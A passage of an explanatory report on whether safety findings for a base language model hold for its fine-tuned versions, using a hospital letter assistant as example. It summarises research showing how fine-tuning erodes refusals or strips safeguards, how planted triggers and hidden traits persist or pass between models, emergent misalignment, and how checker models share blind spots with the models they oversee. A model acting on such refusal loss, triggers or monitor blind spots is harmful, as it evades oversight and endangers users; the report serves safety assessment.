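Safety may fall less when developers tune a model carefully for a specific job. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, object that earlier experiments used more or less arbitrary training settings, whereas a practitioner would keep the version that did the job best. They trained four Llama and Qwen models on four tasks with checkable answers: school maths, science questions with written reasoning, multiple-choice science and yes-or-no reading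 questions. They tried four LoRA settings over five epochs and tested the resulting models on 1,840 harmful requests. They used Llama Guard, Meta's model for recognising unsafe content, to judge the answers.

For the most accurate version of each model on each task, the share of harmful answers rose by less than three percentage points in eight of the 16 combinations, rose by 7.8 points in one and fell in five. The other two results are unreliable because the models had stopped writing coherent answers. Qwen3-4B gave harmful answers to 27 per cent of the requests before fine-tuning and 8.5 per cent after maths training. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two epochs and then less common, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues do not know why.

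The two studies measured different things, because a model can answer a harmful request without saying anything harmful. In both, maths training usually changed little. Together they suggest that both kinds of damage considered in the cost calculations occur. Training on general instructions or code often causes a large fall that a few dozen tests would reveal, while training on a narrow task more often causes a small change. An assessor would need about 1,800 requests, nearly the whole set, to notice that Llama-3.1-8B's harmful answers had risen from 5.1 to 6.9 per cent after maths training.

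Discharge letters are free text, so the medical column of the SafeTune table is probably the better guide for the hospital. The hospital should expect safety to fall by enough for a small check to detect, but it should not assume that a version that passes the check is as safe as the base.

### Testing in another language

A small check can also miss a large fall if it uses the wrong language. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) created 1,000 harmless training examples in English and translated them into eight other languages. They fine-tuned six models of between 0.6 and 4 billion weights in each language, with three seeds. They evaluated 357 models in total, including the originals and runs with other settings. They tested each version on SORRY-Bench in English and in the language used to fine-tune it, with translations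 corrected by native speakers.

The largest effect highlighted was in Gemma-3-4B, which complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese after being trained in that language. In English tests, however, training in other languages generally made it comply with fewer harmful requests. An assessor who tested only in English could therefore conclude that a version trained in another language had become safer.

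That fourfold rise was exceptional, and the direction of change depended on the model. Gemma-3-1B complied with 30 per cent of the English requests before fine-tuning, 66 per cent after training in English and 77 per cent after training in Hindi. Gentler training settings lowered the last two figures to about 44 and 45 per cent, still clearly above the original 30. The smallest Qwen model complied less after fine-tuning, but it also answered fewer harmless requests, so it had probably just become a worse model. In a smaller trial with larger models, Llama-3.1-8B complied more in the English test, while Qwen models of 8 and 14 billion weights complied less.

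Hawkins and colleagues also found no consistent link between these changes and scores on a short test of general knowledge. A hospital cannot infer from good medical answers that a version still refuses what the base refused. A hospital that works in Portuguese needs safety results in Portuguese, and a contract for the base would have to list the languages it covers.

### Whether incoherent answers and poor judges inflate the effect

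Nearly all of these results depend on one model judging another's answers. Suppose the true share of harmful answers is p, and that the judge misses a fraction m of them and wrongly flags a fraction f of the harmless ones. The measured share is

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

If the error rates m and f stay the same after fine-tuning, the measured change is the true change multiplied by 1 − m − f. If both are 10 per cent, a true rise of 20 points would be measured as 16. Constant errors therefore make the damage look smaller than it is. Errors exaggerate the damage only if fine-tuning makes the answers harder to judge.

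This happened in the two results set aside above. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained the Qwen models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was a single letter. The models then often replied to harmful requests with a single letter too, and Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe. The measured share of harmful answers rose from 27 to 49 per cent for the 4-billion-weight model and from 7 to 36 per cent for the 8-billion-weight one. The models had lost the ability to hold a normal conversation, which is a serious fault in an assistant, but a single-letter reply does not help anyone carry out a harmful request.

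Tests that look for standard refusal phrases have a similar weakness, because a meaningless answer contains none and so isn't counted as a refusal. SafeTune uses this method for one of its seven benchmarks, AdvBench. The medical version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 22 per cent of requests on AdvBench but 80 per cent on HarmBench, which uses another model to score answers. Some of that gap may come from the scoring method.

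The choice of benchmark can reverse a conclusion. After maths training, Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer harmful answers than the original model on SORRY-Bench but more on another set of requests, although the same judge scored both. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting a measure of how coherent the answers are alongside any safety score.

These errors make the size of the effect uncertain, but they do not fully account for it. Gemma-3-1B became much more likely to help with harmful requests, while its likelihood of answering harmless ones hardly changed. A general breakdown would not produce that pattern. Fraser and colleagues also used a separate tool to measure how toxic the answers were. After training on Dolly, Mistral's answers to requests for hate speech were more toxic on average, and some were extremely toxic.

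### What the experiments show about large commercial models

Most of the models in these studies have 8 billion weights or fewer, and none of the experiments fine-tuned one of the leading commercial models of 2026. Size alone does not protect a model against deliberate attack. Fraser and colleagues cite work in which researchers trained Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion weights on harmful examples, after which the models refused only about 1 per cent of unsafe requests. Another team removed GPT-4's safeguards with 340 such examples. But these results do not show how fine-tuning on a hospital's own letters would affect a large model.

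The best comparison with a commercial model gave the opposite result from the experiments on open models. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's online service, at $17 to $38 a run, and on average it complied with fewer harmful requests than before. But the version trained on the Dolly dataset produced some threats and crude insults that they had not seen from the original. OpenAI tested each new version against its usage policies before releasing it, according to the service's log. It may also have added other protections during training or use, so Fraser and colleagues could not separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the rest of the service.

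A customer of such a service benefits because the supplier checks every version and pays for the checks. But the customer cannot use those checks as detailed evidence unless the supplier explains what it tested. A hospital that downloads an open model cannot expect the same protection.

### Why harmless training weakens refusals

If researchers understood how fine-tuning damages refusals, an assessor might be able to predict which versions would keep them. One popular explanation is that refusal depends on a few "directions", each a particular combination of changes to many weights. New training might overwrite these directions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which removing a specific 3 per cent of a model's weights destroyed its safety behaviour, whereas removing a similar share elsewhere left its abilities intact.

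But this should rarely happen. If a model has n weights and refusal depends on d directions, a random change to the weights has only about d/n of its squared length in those directions. For 8 billion weights and 100 directions, that is 1 part in 80 million. Several safe fine-tuning methods try to reduce the overlap further by identifying the sensitive directions and keeping each update away from them.

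Springer and colleagues argue that this gives false reassurance. Training follows a curved path, so even if the first update avoids a sensitive direction, later ones can bend towards it. Suppose the movement in that direction starts at zero and the curvature adds a constant acceleration γ (gamma). After training for a time t, the model has moved a distance of about ½γt². If λ (lambda) measures how sharply safety falls in that direction, a movement x causes a loss of about ½λx². Combining the two gives

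loss ≈ ⅛λγ²t⁴

Training for twice as long would then do 16 times as much damage. A developer who tested the model a quarter of the way through training would see only 1/256 of the final damage.

This argument applies only early in training, while the weights are still close to the base's, and only if γ is not zero. It explains how harmless data could cause damage that seems to appear suddenly, but a hospital cannot use it to work out how large γ is for its own letters.

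Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked a similar movement during training. They made a deliberately harmful version of a model and called the difference between its weights and the original's a danger direction. Then they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless Dolly examples and measured how far its weights moved in two such directions. The movement kept increasing, quickly at first and then more slowly. The model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during the fast phase, but dropped below 1 during the slower one. The model seems to have tolerated a certain amount of change and then failed quickly, so a developer who stopped testing early would have missed most of the damage. They also use these directions to give each training example a risk score, which could help a developer find examples to leave out.

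A different explanation is that the model still recognises harmful requests but no longer acts on that recognition. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that models which had refused almost every harmful request answered up to 85.7 per cent of them after training on only 100 harmless examples. In one such model, the signal for refusing still grew stronger through successive layers, but a signal for complying grew earlier and became larger. Copying activity between the original and the fine-tuned model showed that the final layers largely determined whether the model refused or complied.

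Two further results support this account. Starting the model's answer with a fixed refusal-style opening halved the success rate of harmful requests without changing any weights, so the model must have kept some of what it needed to refuse. When Guo and colleagues selected training examples that conflicted least with safety training, refusal collapsed about as badly as with random examples, so overwriting by a few unlucky examples cannot be the whole cause. A hospital therefore should not expect to protect refusals just by removing suspicious-looking letters from its training data.

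None of these explanations fits every result. Springer and colleagues' theory predicts growing damage in early training but does not explain the recovery that Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw in later epochs. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA reduced the early collapse but protected less as the amount of data grew. Seth and colleagues note that some researchers doubt whether changes to safety and changes to ability occupy separate directions. An assessor cannot yet use any of these theories to calculate how much worse a particular version will be than its base.

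Harmful effects can also spread far beyond the subject of the training. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write insecure computer code and found that it then behaved badly in response to many unrelated questions. They called this effect, in which training on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour, "emergent misalignment". Their training data was flawed on purpose, so ordinary discharge letters might not have the same effect, but the result shows why a developer cannot safely limit new tests to the subject of the new data.

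### Preventing and repairing the damage

SafeTune offers four kinds of remedy. Developers can add a correction to the weights of the fine-tuned version, repeat the fine-tuning with protections, train the version further to make it unlearn harmful answers, or adjust its internal activity each time it produces text. The simplest correction to the weights, task arithmetic, takes seconds. A developer subtracts the weights of the original model from those of a copy that has had extra safety training, then adds a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned version.

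The table gives the average refusal rates that Seth and colleagues report for four versions, as percentages.

| Version | Original model | After fine-tuning | Task arithmetic | Protected fine-tuning | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 80 | 78 | 97 | 94 | 94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 80 | 52 | 73 | 94 | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80 | 51 | 71 | 95 | 99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78 | 14 | 68 | 89 | 99 |

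Many of the repaired versions refuse more than the base did. This may be an improvement, or they may now refuse too much, and Seth and colleagues warn that their average cannot show which. Either way, these repaired versions differ from the base, so the base's test results do not describe them either.

Repairs can also make a fine-tuned model worse. Seth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its score on medical examination questions fell only slightly, from 52.5 to 50.6 per cent, but its refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 87 to 57.5 per cent. An attempted repair using task arithmetic at full strength reduced the refusal rate further, to 13.5 per cent, and the medical score to 20.7 per cent. The best of the more careful repairs, which adjusted only selected layers, took 4.3 seconds. It raised the refusal rate to 72 per cent, recovering about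 half of the lost refusals, and the medical score to 53.1 per cent.

Protecting safety during fine-tuning can make a model less useful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which finds how safety training changed the original model's weights and keeps later updates in line with that change. On the science questions with written reasoning, the safest setting reduced Llama-3.2-1B's harmful answers from 10.8 to 6.0 per cent, but also reduced its accuracy from 55 to 46 per cent. For Qwen3-8B on the same task, harmful answers rose slightly, from 5.7 to 6.6 per cent, and accuracy fell by ten percentage points. A developer who applies such a method still has to test the fine-tuned model.

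### Bias, truthfulness and general ability

Refusal tests can miss the faults that matter most in a particular job. In another case study, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell by only four points, from 91.5 to 87.5 per cent. But on requests designed to provoke unfair lending, the share of answers that justified a decision by characteristics such as sex or religion rose from 66.7 to 95.8 per cent. The published percentages fit a test of 24 requests, which would mean a rise from 16 answers to 23, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The best combination of repairs lowered the share to 83.3 per cent, still worse than before fine-tuning. The original model was already unfit for this use, which a general refusal benchmark would not have revealed.

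In *SAFE-DRIFT*, Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this kind of side effect by choosing the training data. Their method estimates which changes to the weights would most alter the model's answers to a set of reference questions. It then looks for examples that improve the target skill while keeping the estimated change in those answers below a set limit. In one experiment, they fine-tuned OLMo-2-7B on a quarter of a collection of medical questions. With randomly chosen examples, accuracy on a medical examination rose by 3.3 points, and the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 6.9 points. With their method, the TruthfulQA score fell by 3.8 points, but medical accuracy rose by only 1.5 points, less than half the gain from random selection.

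Some side effects were good. When Jung and colleagues trained the same base on sympathetic conversations, its maths and general knowledge scores improved. After training on code, their method produced the smallest average change on a test of social stereotypes, but results varied so much between random seeds that this advantage may be due to chance.

Jung and colleagues also derive a limit that could be useful to an assessor. Let D be the average divergence between the base's and the version's probabilities for complete answers to the reference questions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two are identical). For any kind of bad answer, the average increase in its probability is at most

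√(D/2)

This gives a value for δ, the extra failure rate in the cost calculations, without anyone judging the answers. If D is 0.0002, a bad answer can become at most one percentage point more likely. But D accumulates with each word of the answer. At an average divergence of 0.001 per word, the limit is about 2 percentage points for a one-word answer and 39 for a 300-word letter. The method therefore suits a model that sorts referrals into urgent and routine much better than one that writes letters. It also requires reference questions that resemble real use.

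| Claim about the base | Did it survive fine-tuning? |
|---|---|
| It refuses harmful requests at a stated rate | Usually not, though some Qwen models and GPT-4o-mini improved |
| Its safety results in English apply in other languages | No; changes in the two could go in opposite directions |
| It is truthful and treats groups fairly to a stated degree | Not reliably, on fewer and smaller experiments |
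| It has a stated level of general or medical knowledge | Often to within a few points, but Guo and colleagues saw a fall of about 10 per cent on science questions |
| It can answer open questions in coherent sentences | Usually, but not after some training on single-letter answers |

For the letter assistant, the most useful claims about a base were that it copies drug names and doses correctly and that it ignores instructions hidden in patients' notes. These experiments measured neither behaviour, and Seth and colleagues list hidden instructions among the threats they did not test. A developer who fine-tunes a base on discharge letters would therefore have to measure both behaviours again.

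## Experiments on faults that pass from a base model to its versions

Fine-tuning often weakens a base model's good behaviour but may leave its defects unchanged. Whether a base is worth examining deeply depends largely on how often its versions inherit those defects.

### Twenty versions with one shared fault

In a common-cause failure, one underlying problem, such as a flood or a loss of cooling, makes several systems fail together. McDermid and colleagues distinguish this from a common-mode failure, in which systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they run the same software. A defect in a base model could produce both kinds of failure.

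Suppose each of N versions has a probability p of containing a defect. If the defect arises independently in each version, the probability that all N have it is pᴺ. If it comes only from the base and every version inherits it, that probability is p. The table compares the two cases for N = 20 and p = 0.01.

| | Independent defects | One inherited defect |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of faulty versions (Np) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
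| Chance that at least one version is faulty | 18% | 1% |
| Chance that all 20 are faulty | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1% |

Each hospital faces a 1 per cent risk to its own letters either way, but a health service has more reason to worry about the inherited defect, because it could affect all 20 hospitals at once and leave none to take over the work.

Searching for defects takes less work when versions inherit them from the base. Suppose a search finds a defect nine times in ten. Reducing the expected number of faulty versions from 0.2 to 0.02 then takes 20 searches if defects arise independently in each version, but only one if the defect is in the base.

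But if that one search misses a defect, every version keeps it. Suppose instead that 20 hospitals each make a shallow search of their own version, with a 30 per cent chance of finding an inherited defect. The chance that all of them miss it is 0.7²⁰, or about 1 in 1,250. Many shallow searches can therefore beat one deep search, provided that the hospitals share their findings and use different methods, since hospitals that all run the same benchmark will probably miss the same defects.

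### Bias that survives in image models

Bias is the inherited fault that researchers have studied most closely. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) found in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* that image models can keep a bias after fine-tuning on data that contain no trace of it. A model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had learned to associate yellow circles with tennis balls. The researchers fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, a collection with no tennis balls, and added yellow circles to the test images. The circles changed the fine-tuned model's answers but had no such effect on a model trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

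A simple classifier shows how a fault in a base model can survive fine-tuning. Suppose the classifier multiplies each input x by a set of weights w, and each training step changes w by a multiple of an example x. If a feature v never appears in the new examples, so that v·x = 0 for all of them, no step can change w·v, the classifier's sensitivity to that feature. Large networks are more complicated, but the same reasoning suggests that fine-tuning on letters from adult wards may not correct a fault in how the base handles children's doses.

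Salman and colleagues studied hidden behaviour by planting an artificial visual trigger in a base model. The trigger still caused errors after the model was fine-tuned on a range of other tasks, though fewer when fine-tuning could change every weight than when it changed only the last layer. How much of the effect survived did not clearly depend on how often the trigger had appeared in the base model's training data. Fine-tuning on data designed to counteract the trigger removed its effect, but only when every weight could change.

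A hospital could not prepare such data without knowing the trigger, and Goldwasser and colleagues' proof shows that queries might never reveal it. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) reports that at least one method of searching a version for planted triggers needs the base's weights to work well, so the hospital should keep a copy of them. Salman and colleagues tested image classifiers, so planted behaviour may last a longer or shorter time in a large language model.

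Ordinary biases are easier to correct because people can identify them. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* also found that fine-tuned models could inherit bias, but that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data could correct it.

### Mixed results in language models

An early test on language models found much less inheritance. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the model RoBERTa to identify people's occupations from online biographies and, separately, to recognise toxic comments on Wikipedia. Before fine-tuning, they altered the bias in the base by adding random noise to some of its weights or by applying a method for removing stereotypes. They also tried starting from random weights, with no pre-training.

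These changes made little difference to the finished models. However much bias they removed from the base, the occupation model was still 1.3 times as likely to identify a surgeon correctly if the biography used "he" instead of "she". The fine-tuning data explained much more of the finished models' bias. When the share of biographies using "she" in an occupation was 10 per cent higher, the model's relative success with those biographies was 6.5 per cent higher. A large reduction in the base's bias was associated with a rise of only 0.5 per cent in the same measure.

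Bias before and after fine-tuning was still correlated, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for toxic comments. Steed and colleagues attribute most of this correlation to the texts used in both stages of training, which reflect the same society. An assessor who sees the same bias in a base and its version therefore cannot assume that correcting the base would have prevented it. Correcting the fine-tuning data was not simple either, because balancing the pronouns in each occupation hardly changed the result.

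*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) had more success changing the base. It reports that a model trained to avoid bias in one task can keep the benefit when it is then fine-tuned on another, with no further precautions.

More recent studies of larger models have found stronger links. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, measured how strongly four models associated 40 occupations with men or women, then adapted the models with written instructions and examples. The correlation between bias before and after adaptation was at least 0.94 for every model, so occupations leaned the same way as before, but the size of the bias could still change. In Llama 3 70B, instructions alone reduced the average bias from 22 to 10 per cent. A base assessor could therefore tell users the direction of a bias, but not how large it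 would be in their own system.

This persistence is not surprising, because prompting does not change the weights. But Sivakumar and colleagues also compared models before and after general instruction training, which does change the weights, and found correlations above 0.98 for two of the models. They make no claim about the cause. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes a similar difference in other research, with weak links in some fine-tuning studies and stronger ones after prompting.

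Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested more directly whether the base model causes its versions' biases by swapping the fine-tuning data of two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90 per cent survival rate to one with a 10 per cent death rate. Versions with the same base resembled one another more than versions with the same fine-tuning data. Neither grouping was tight, however. On a measure where 1 means clearly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones, grouping the versions by base scored 0.10 and by fine-tuning data 0.03. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

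The difference from Steed and colleagues' result may come from what the fine-tuning data taught. Hundreds of thousands of biographies give a model direct examples of which pronouns go with which occupation, whereas general instructions contain little about how to compare survival and death rates. If so, fine-tuning on discharge letters would largely determine how the hospital's assistant describes male and female patients, but would leave in place any bias on subjects the letters rarely cover.

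### Safety weaknesses shared by versions of one base

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found a much closer resemblance in how models fail safety tests. They used 75 base models, three trained separately on each of 25 datasets. They gave each base the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, and tested the 150 models on 3,212 harmful requests disguised to get past safeguards.

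Two models from the same base failed on nearly the same requests, with a correlation of 0.984 after allowing for sampling noise. The correlation was 0.811 for models whose bases came from separate runs on the same data, and 0.779 for models whose bases had different data. Most of the extra resemblance therefore came from sharing a single training run. Even repeating a run with the same data, order and starting weights produced models with a correlation of only about 0.84. A developer who retrains a base from scratch cannot rely on the old list of weaknesses, even if the training recipe is unchanged.

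The result is encouraging for a shared assessment, but limited. The models in each pair from one base differed only in the order of their safety examples, and fine-tuning on discharge letters would change a model much more. None of the models had more than 1 billion weights. When one model failed on a request at least nine times in ten, the other model in the pair did so in only 75 per cent of cases. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees* cites better evidence about real fine-tuning, from a study in which attacks developed on a base worked better on its fine-tuned versions than attacks developed on unrelated models did.

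### Traits that pass between versions

A shared base can also help a trait pass from one version to another. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In the experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the researchers told a "teacher" model to love cats and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output containing anything but numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes acquired the teacher's preference and named cats when asked for its favourite animal.

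Cloud and colleagues' explanation requires the teacher and student to start with the same weights. Training the student to imitate any of the teacher's output can then move the student's weights towards the teacher's. They found no transfer between models with independent starting weights.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find some transfer, but it was usually much weaker. They ran thousands of trials with small models from the Pythia and OLMo families, and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The table shows how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did, and the median rise in probability among those students.

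| Student's base compared with teacher's | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and data | 37% | 2.5 points |

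Larger models show a similar gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student trained on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers. A Llama student trained on the same sequences did so in a few per cent. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that skills and hidden triggers can also pass this way. After training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions, a student from the same base gained up to 32.5 percentage points on a letter-counting test, while a student from a different base gained nothing.

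The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the size of the LoRA add-on and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the instructions given with each question. One student, taught to prefer wolves, named them in 50 per cent of answers when given the same standard instructions as in training. Without those instructions, it named them in 13 per cent, close to the original 9 per cent. But Tang and colleagues saw transfer with full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model, so avoiding LoRA does not reliably prevent it.

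Suppose one hospital's assistant has developed a preference for a particular brand of drug, and a second hospital fine-tunes the same base model on synthetic letters written by that assistant. The second hospital's model could acquire the preference even if staff deleted every letter that mentions the drug. Assessing the base would not reveal the preference, because the base never had it. The experiments mostly tested preferences for animals, so the risk from hospital letters is uncertain, but the second hospital could easily reduce it by using a model with a different base to write the letters.

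### When one model checks another

Models that share a base may also make the same mistakes, which matters when a hospital uses one to check another. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. On a second set, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent, and having the same developer added about 7 percentage points to the agreement, while having the same architecture added about 8. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

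Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen model. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. With random, independent rankings, that share would be 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent. Some of the difference is reasonable, because good recruiters would also agree that certain applicants were unsuitable, but errors shared by the models would also leave suitable applicants with no interviews.

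Suppose the letter assistant omits an allergy from 1 letter in 100, and a second model that checks the letters misses 10 per cent of planted omissions in a test. If the second model's misses are unrelated to the causes of the assistant's mistakes, 1 letter in 1,000 reaches the doctor with an allergy missing. But if both models tend to fail on the same notes, the second might miss 60 per cent of the assistant's real omissions, and 6 letters in 1,000 would reach the doctor with an allergy missing. The hospital should therefore test the checking model on mistakes that the assistant has actually made.

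McDermid and colleagues warn that even separate models may share limitations if trained on the same data. Choosing a checker from another developer may still help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code and documents that one model had written. Two reviews by that model found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by it and one by a different model found 56.7 per cent. However, the mixed pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by the strongest outside model, so some of the gain may come from using a better reviewer.

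Studies disagree about how different the leading models are. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of three models from different developers overlapped by only 16 to 21 per cent. Independent errors would produce a 16 per cent overlap if each model was wrong about 28 per cent of the time, but if the models were more accurate, the same overlap would indicate shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two kinds of automated judge.

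Adding more models gives diminishing returns. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a finding that nine leading models acting as judges provide about as much independent information as two. By the usual formula, n votes with an average correlation ρ (rho) are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Nine votes are worth two when ρ is about 0.44, and at that correlation no number of judges would be worth more than 2.3. The conventional dose-checking program has no training in common with the assistant, so its errors are much less likely to coincide with the assistant's.

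### Faults that appear only after adaptation

Suppose a base has a certain fault with probability p, a version inherits it with probability h, and fine-tuning creates the fault afresh with probability f. When these probabilities are small, the share of faulty versions that a perfect assessment of the base could identify is about

ph / (ph + f)

With the invented values p = 0.01 and h = 0.8, that share is 80 per cent if f is 0.002 and 44 per cent if f is 0.01. Testing the base is therefore the best way to find faults that fine-tuning rarely creates or removes, such as a false association that the new data don't cover. It is a poor way to find lost refusals, because fine-tuning removes refusals from so many versions.

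Some faults have causes in both the base model and its fine-tuning. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) compared how a general Llama model and a cybersecurity model of the same design judged whether computer commands were dangerous. The cybersecurity model used much of the same internal machinery, but its fine-tuning had tied the decision more closely to particular words. This created a weakness that standard tests missed. Someone assessing only the base model might have described the shared machinery, but could not have found the weakness, because it did not exist before fine-tuning.

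### Why repairing a base does not repair its versions

A fully fine-tuned version is a separate file, so the developer's later changes to the base don't affect it. The hospital has to either repeat its fine-tuning on the corrected base or repair its own version, and then test the result.

If the developer corrects the base weights from W to W′, the hospital can attach its old LoRA add-on to the new base and run W′ + BA. But the hospital trained BA to work with W, so nobody has tested the combination, and the add-on may depend on the fault. Only versions that use prompts or retrieval receive the correction as soon as the supplier replaces the base, and they also receive every other change in the new release.

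*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) offers a way to patch fine-tuned models without further training. Its test models came from two families of small open models on Hugging Face. Each owner still has to apply the patch and check the patched version. The base developer may not know whom to warn, because model-sharing sites do not require people to name the base they used. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), a survey, describes finding and correcting unsafe changes that persist through a line of models as part of the field's central challenge.

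A base assessment is therefore worth more before release, when repairing a fault once protects every later user. If 20 hospitals have already fine-tuned the base, each version needs its own repair, and at the invented price of $40,000 for each smaller check, retesting alone would cost $800,000.

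## Trials of methods that re-check only what changed

Retesting would take less work if an assessor could identify which findings a change had not affected and re-check only the rest. Researchers have tried this with safety cases, mathematical proofs, test results and the internal activity of models.

### Reopening part of a safety case

Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) write in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* that, under current practice, a retrained model needs a full assessment and a new safety case, because developers may be unable to predict how even a small change in the training data will affect the model. They propose "transfer assurance", in which some parts of the safety case stay fixed and assessors redo the others. The idea comes from transfer learning, where a developer freezes most of a trained network and retrains only some of its layers.

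In the process, developers first build the model, its safety case, and monitors to detect anything that would make the case invalid. For example, if the case for a speech recogniser assumes adult voices, a monitor should detect children's voices.

When a monitor raises an alarm, or a developer wants to improve the model, people who know the safety case judge which of its claims the change affects. They may restrict how people use the system instead of retraining it. If they do retrain, they try to keep as much of the old evidence valid as possible. They then update the model, the safety case and the monitors. Assessors have to check new data and labels, but may not need to repeat their checks of old data and frozen parts of the model.

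Suppose the hospital with the discharge-letter assistant opens a stroke unit. It adds 600 stroke letters to the 5,000 in its fine-tuning data, corrects 200 old letters that left out an allergy, and retrains the assistant. The table shows how transfer assurance applies to this change.

| Part of the safety case | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Records of how the base's developer collected its data | Stands |
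| Checks that the 4,800 untouched letters are accurate and anonymous | Stands |
| The same checks on the stroke letters and the corrected letters | Someone has to do them |
| The program that compares doses with the prescribing record | Stands, if the stroke unit uses the same kind of record |
| Error rates in drafts | Reopened for every ward |
| Evidence that doctors catch the remaining errors | Reopened if the new version makes different kinds of error |

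The hospital has to re-check the error rates for every ward because training on stroke letters can change how the model writes about a broken hip. Freezing weights would help only if the hospital retrained just the last few layers, since the earlier layers would then respond to each input exactly as before. LoRA does not meet that condition, because its add-on usually changes the activity of many layers.

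Picardi and colleagues report no trial of their process. They say they do not yet have a strategy for partly assuring a model retrained in steps, and that no guidance exists on whether to gather new data, relabel old data or narrow the system's use. For now, transfer assurance is a sensible way to organise the work. It would spare the hospital some checks of data and documents, but doctors would still have to review drafts, which was the largest item in the earlier cost example.

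### Reusing the route to a proof

Software can prove some claims about a neural network that tests could only check on a sample of inputs. A robustness certificate, for example, is a proof that the network gives the same answer for every input in a defined region, such as every copy of a photograph in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a set amount.

The program that looks for the proof, called a verifier, calculates the range of values that each unit in the network can take, layer by layer. Many networks use units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative number into zero. Suppose a tiny network computes

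ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

for x between −1 and 1, and someone wants to prove that the result never exceeds 1. Each term can reach 1, so the ranges alone allow a result of 2 and the proof fails. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If x is zero or more, the second term is zero and the result is at most 1. If x is negative, the first term is zero and the result is again at most 1. Together, the two cases prove the claim.

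Larger networks need splits within splits, and a network with n such units could need up to 2ⁿ cases. Much of the work therefore goes into finding a few splits that are enough.

Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, built a tool called IVAN that records these splits and reuses them when someone changes the weights. In their worked example, the verifier needed nine range calculations to prove a claim about the original network. Four failed and led to splits, which left five cases it could prove. For the changed network, IVAN can start from those five cases and skip the four calculations that failed. It also drops a split that had helped little, which reduces the work to three calculations.

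IVAN still proves each remaining case on the new network, so an unsuitable record can slow the check but cannot produce a false proof. Reusing a base model's test results, however, can lead to false conclusions about a specialised version.

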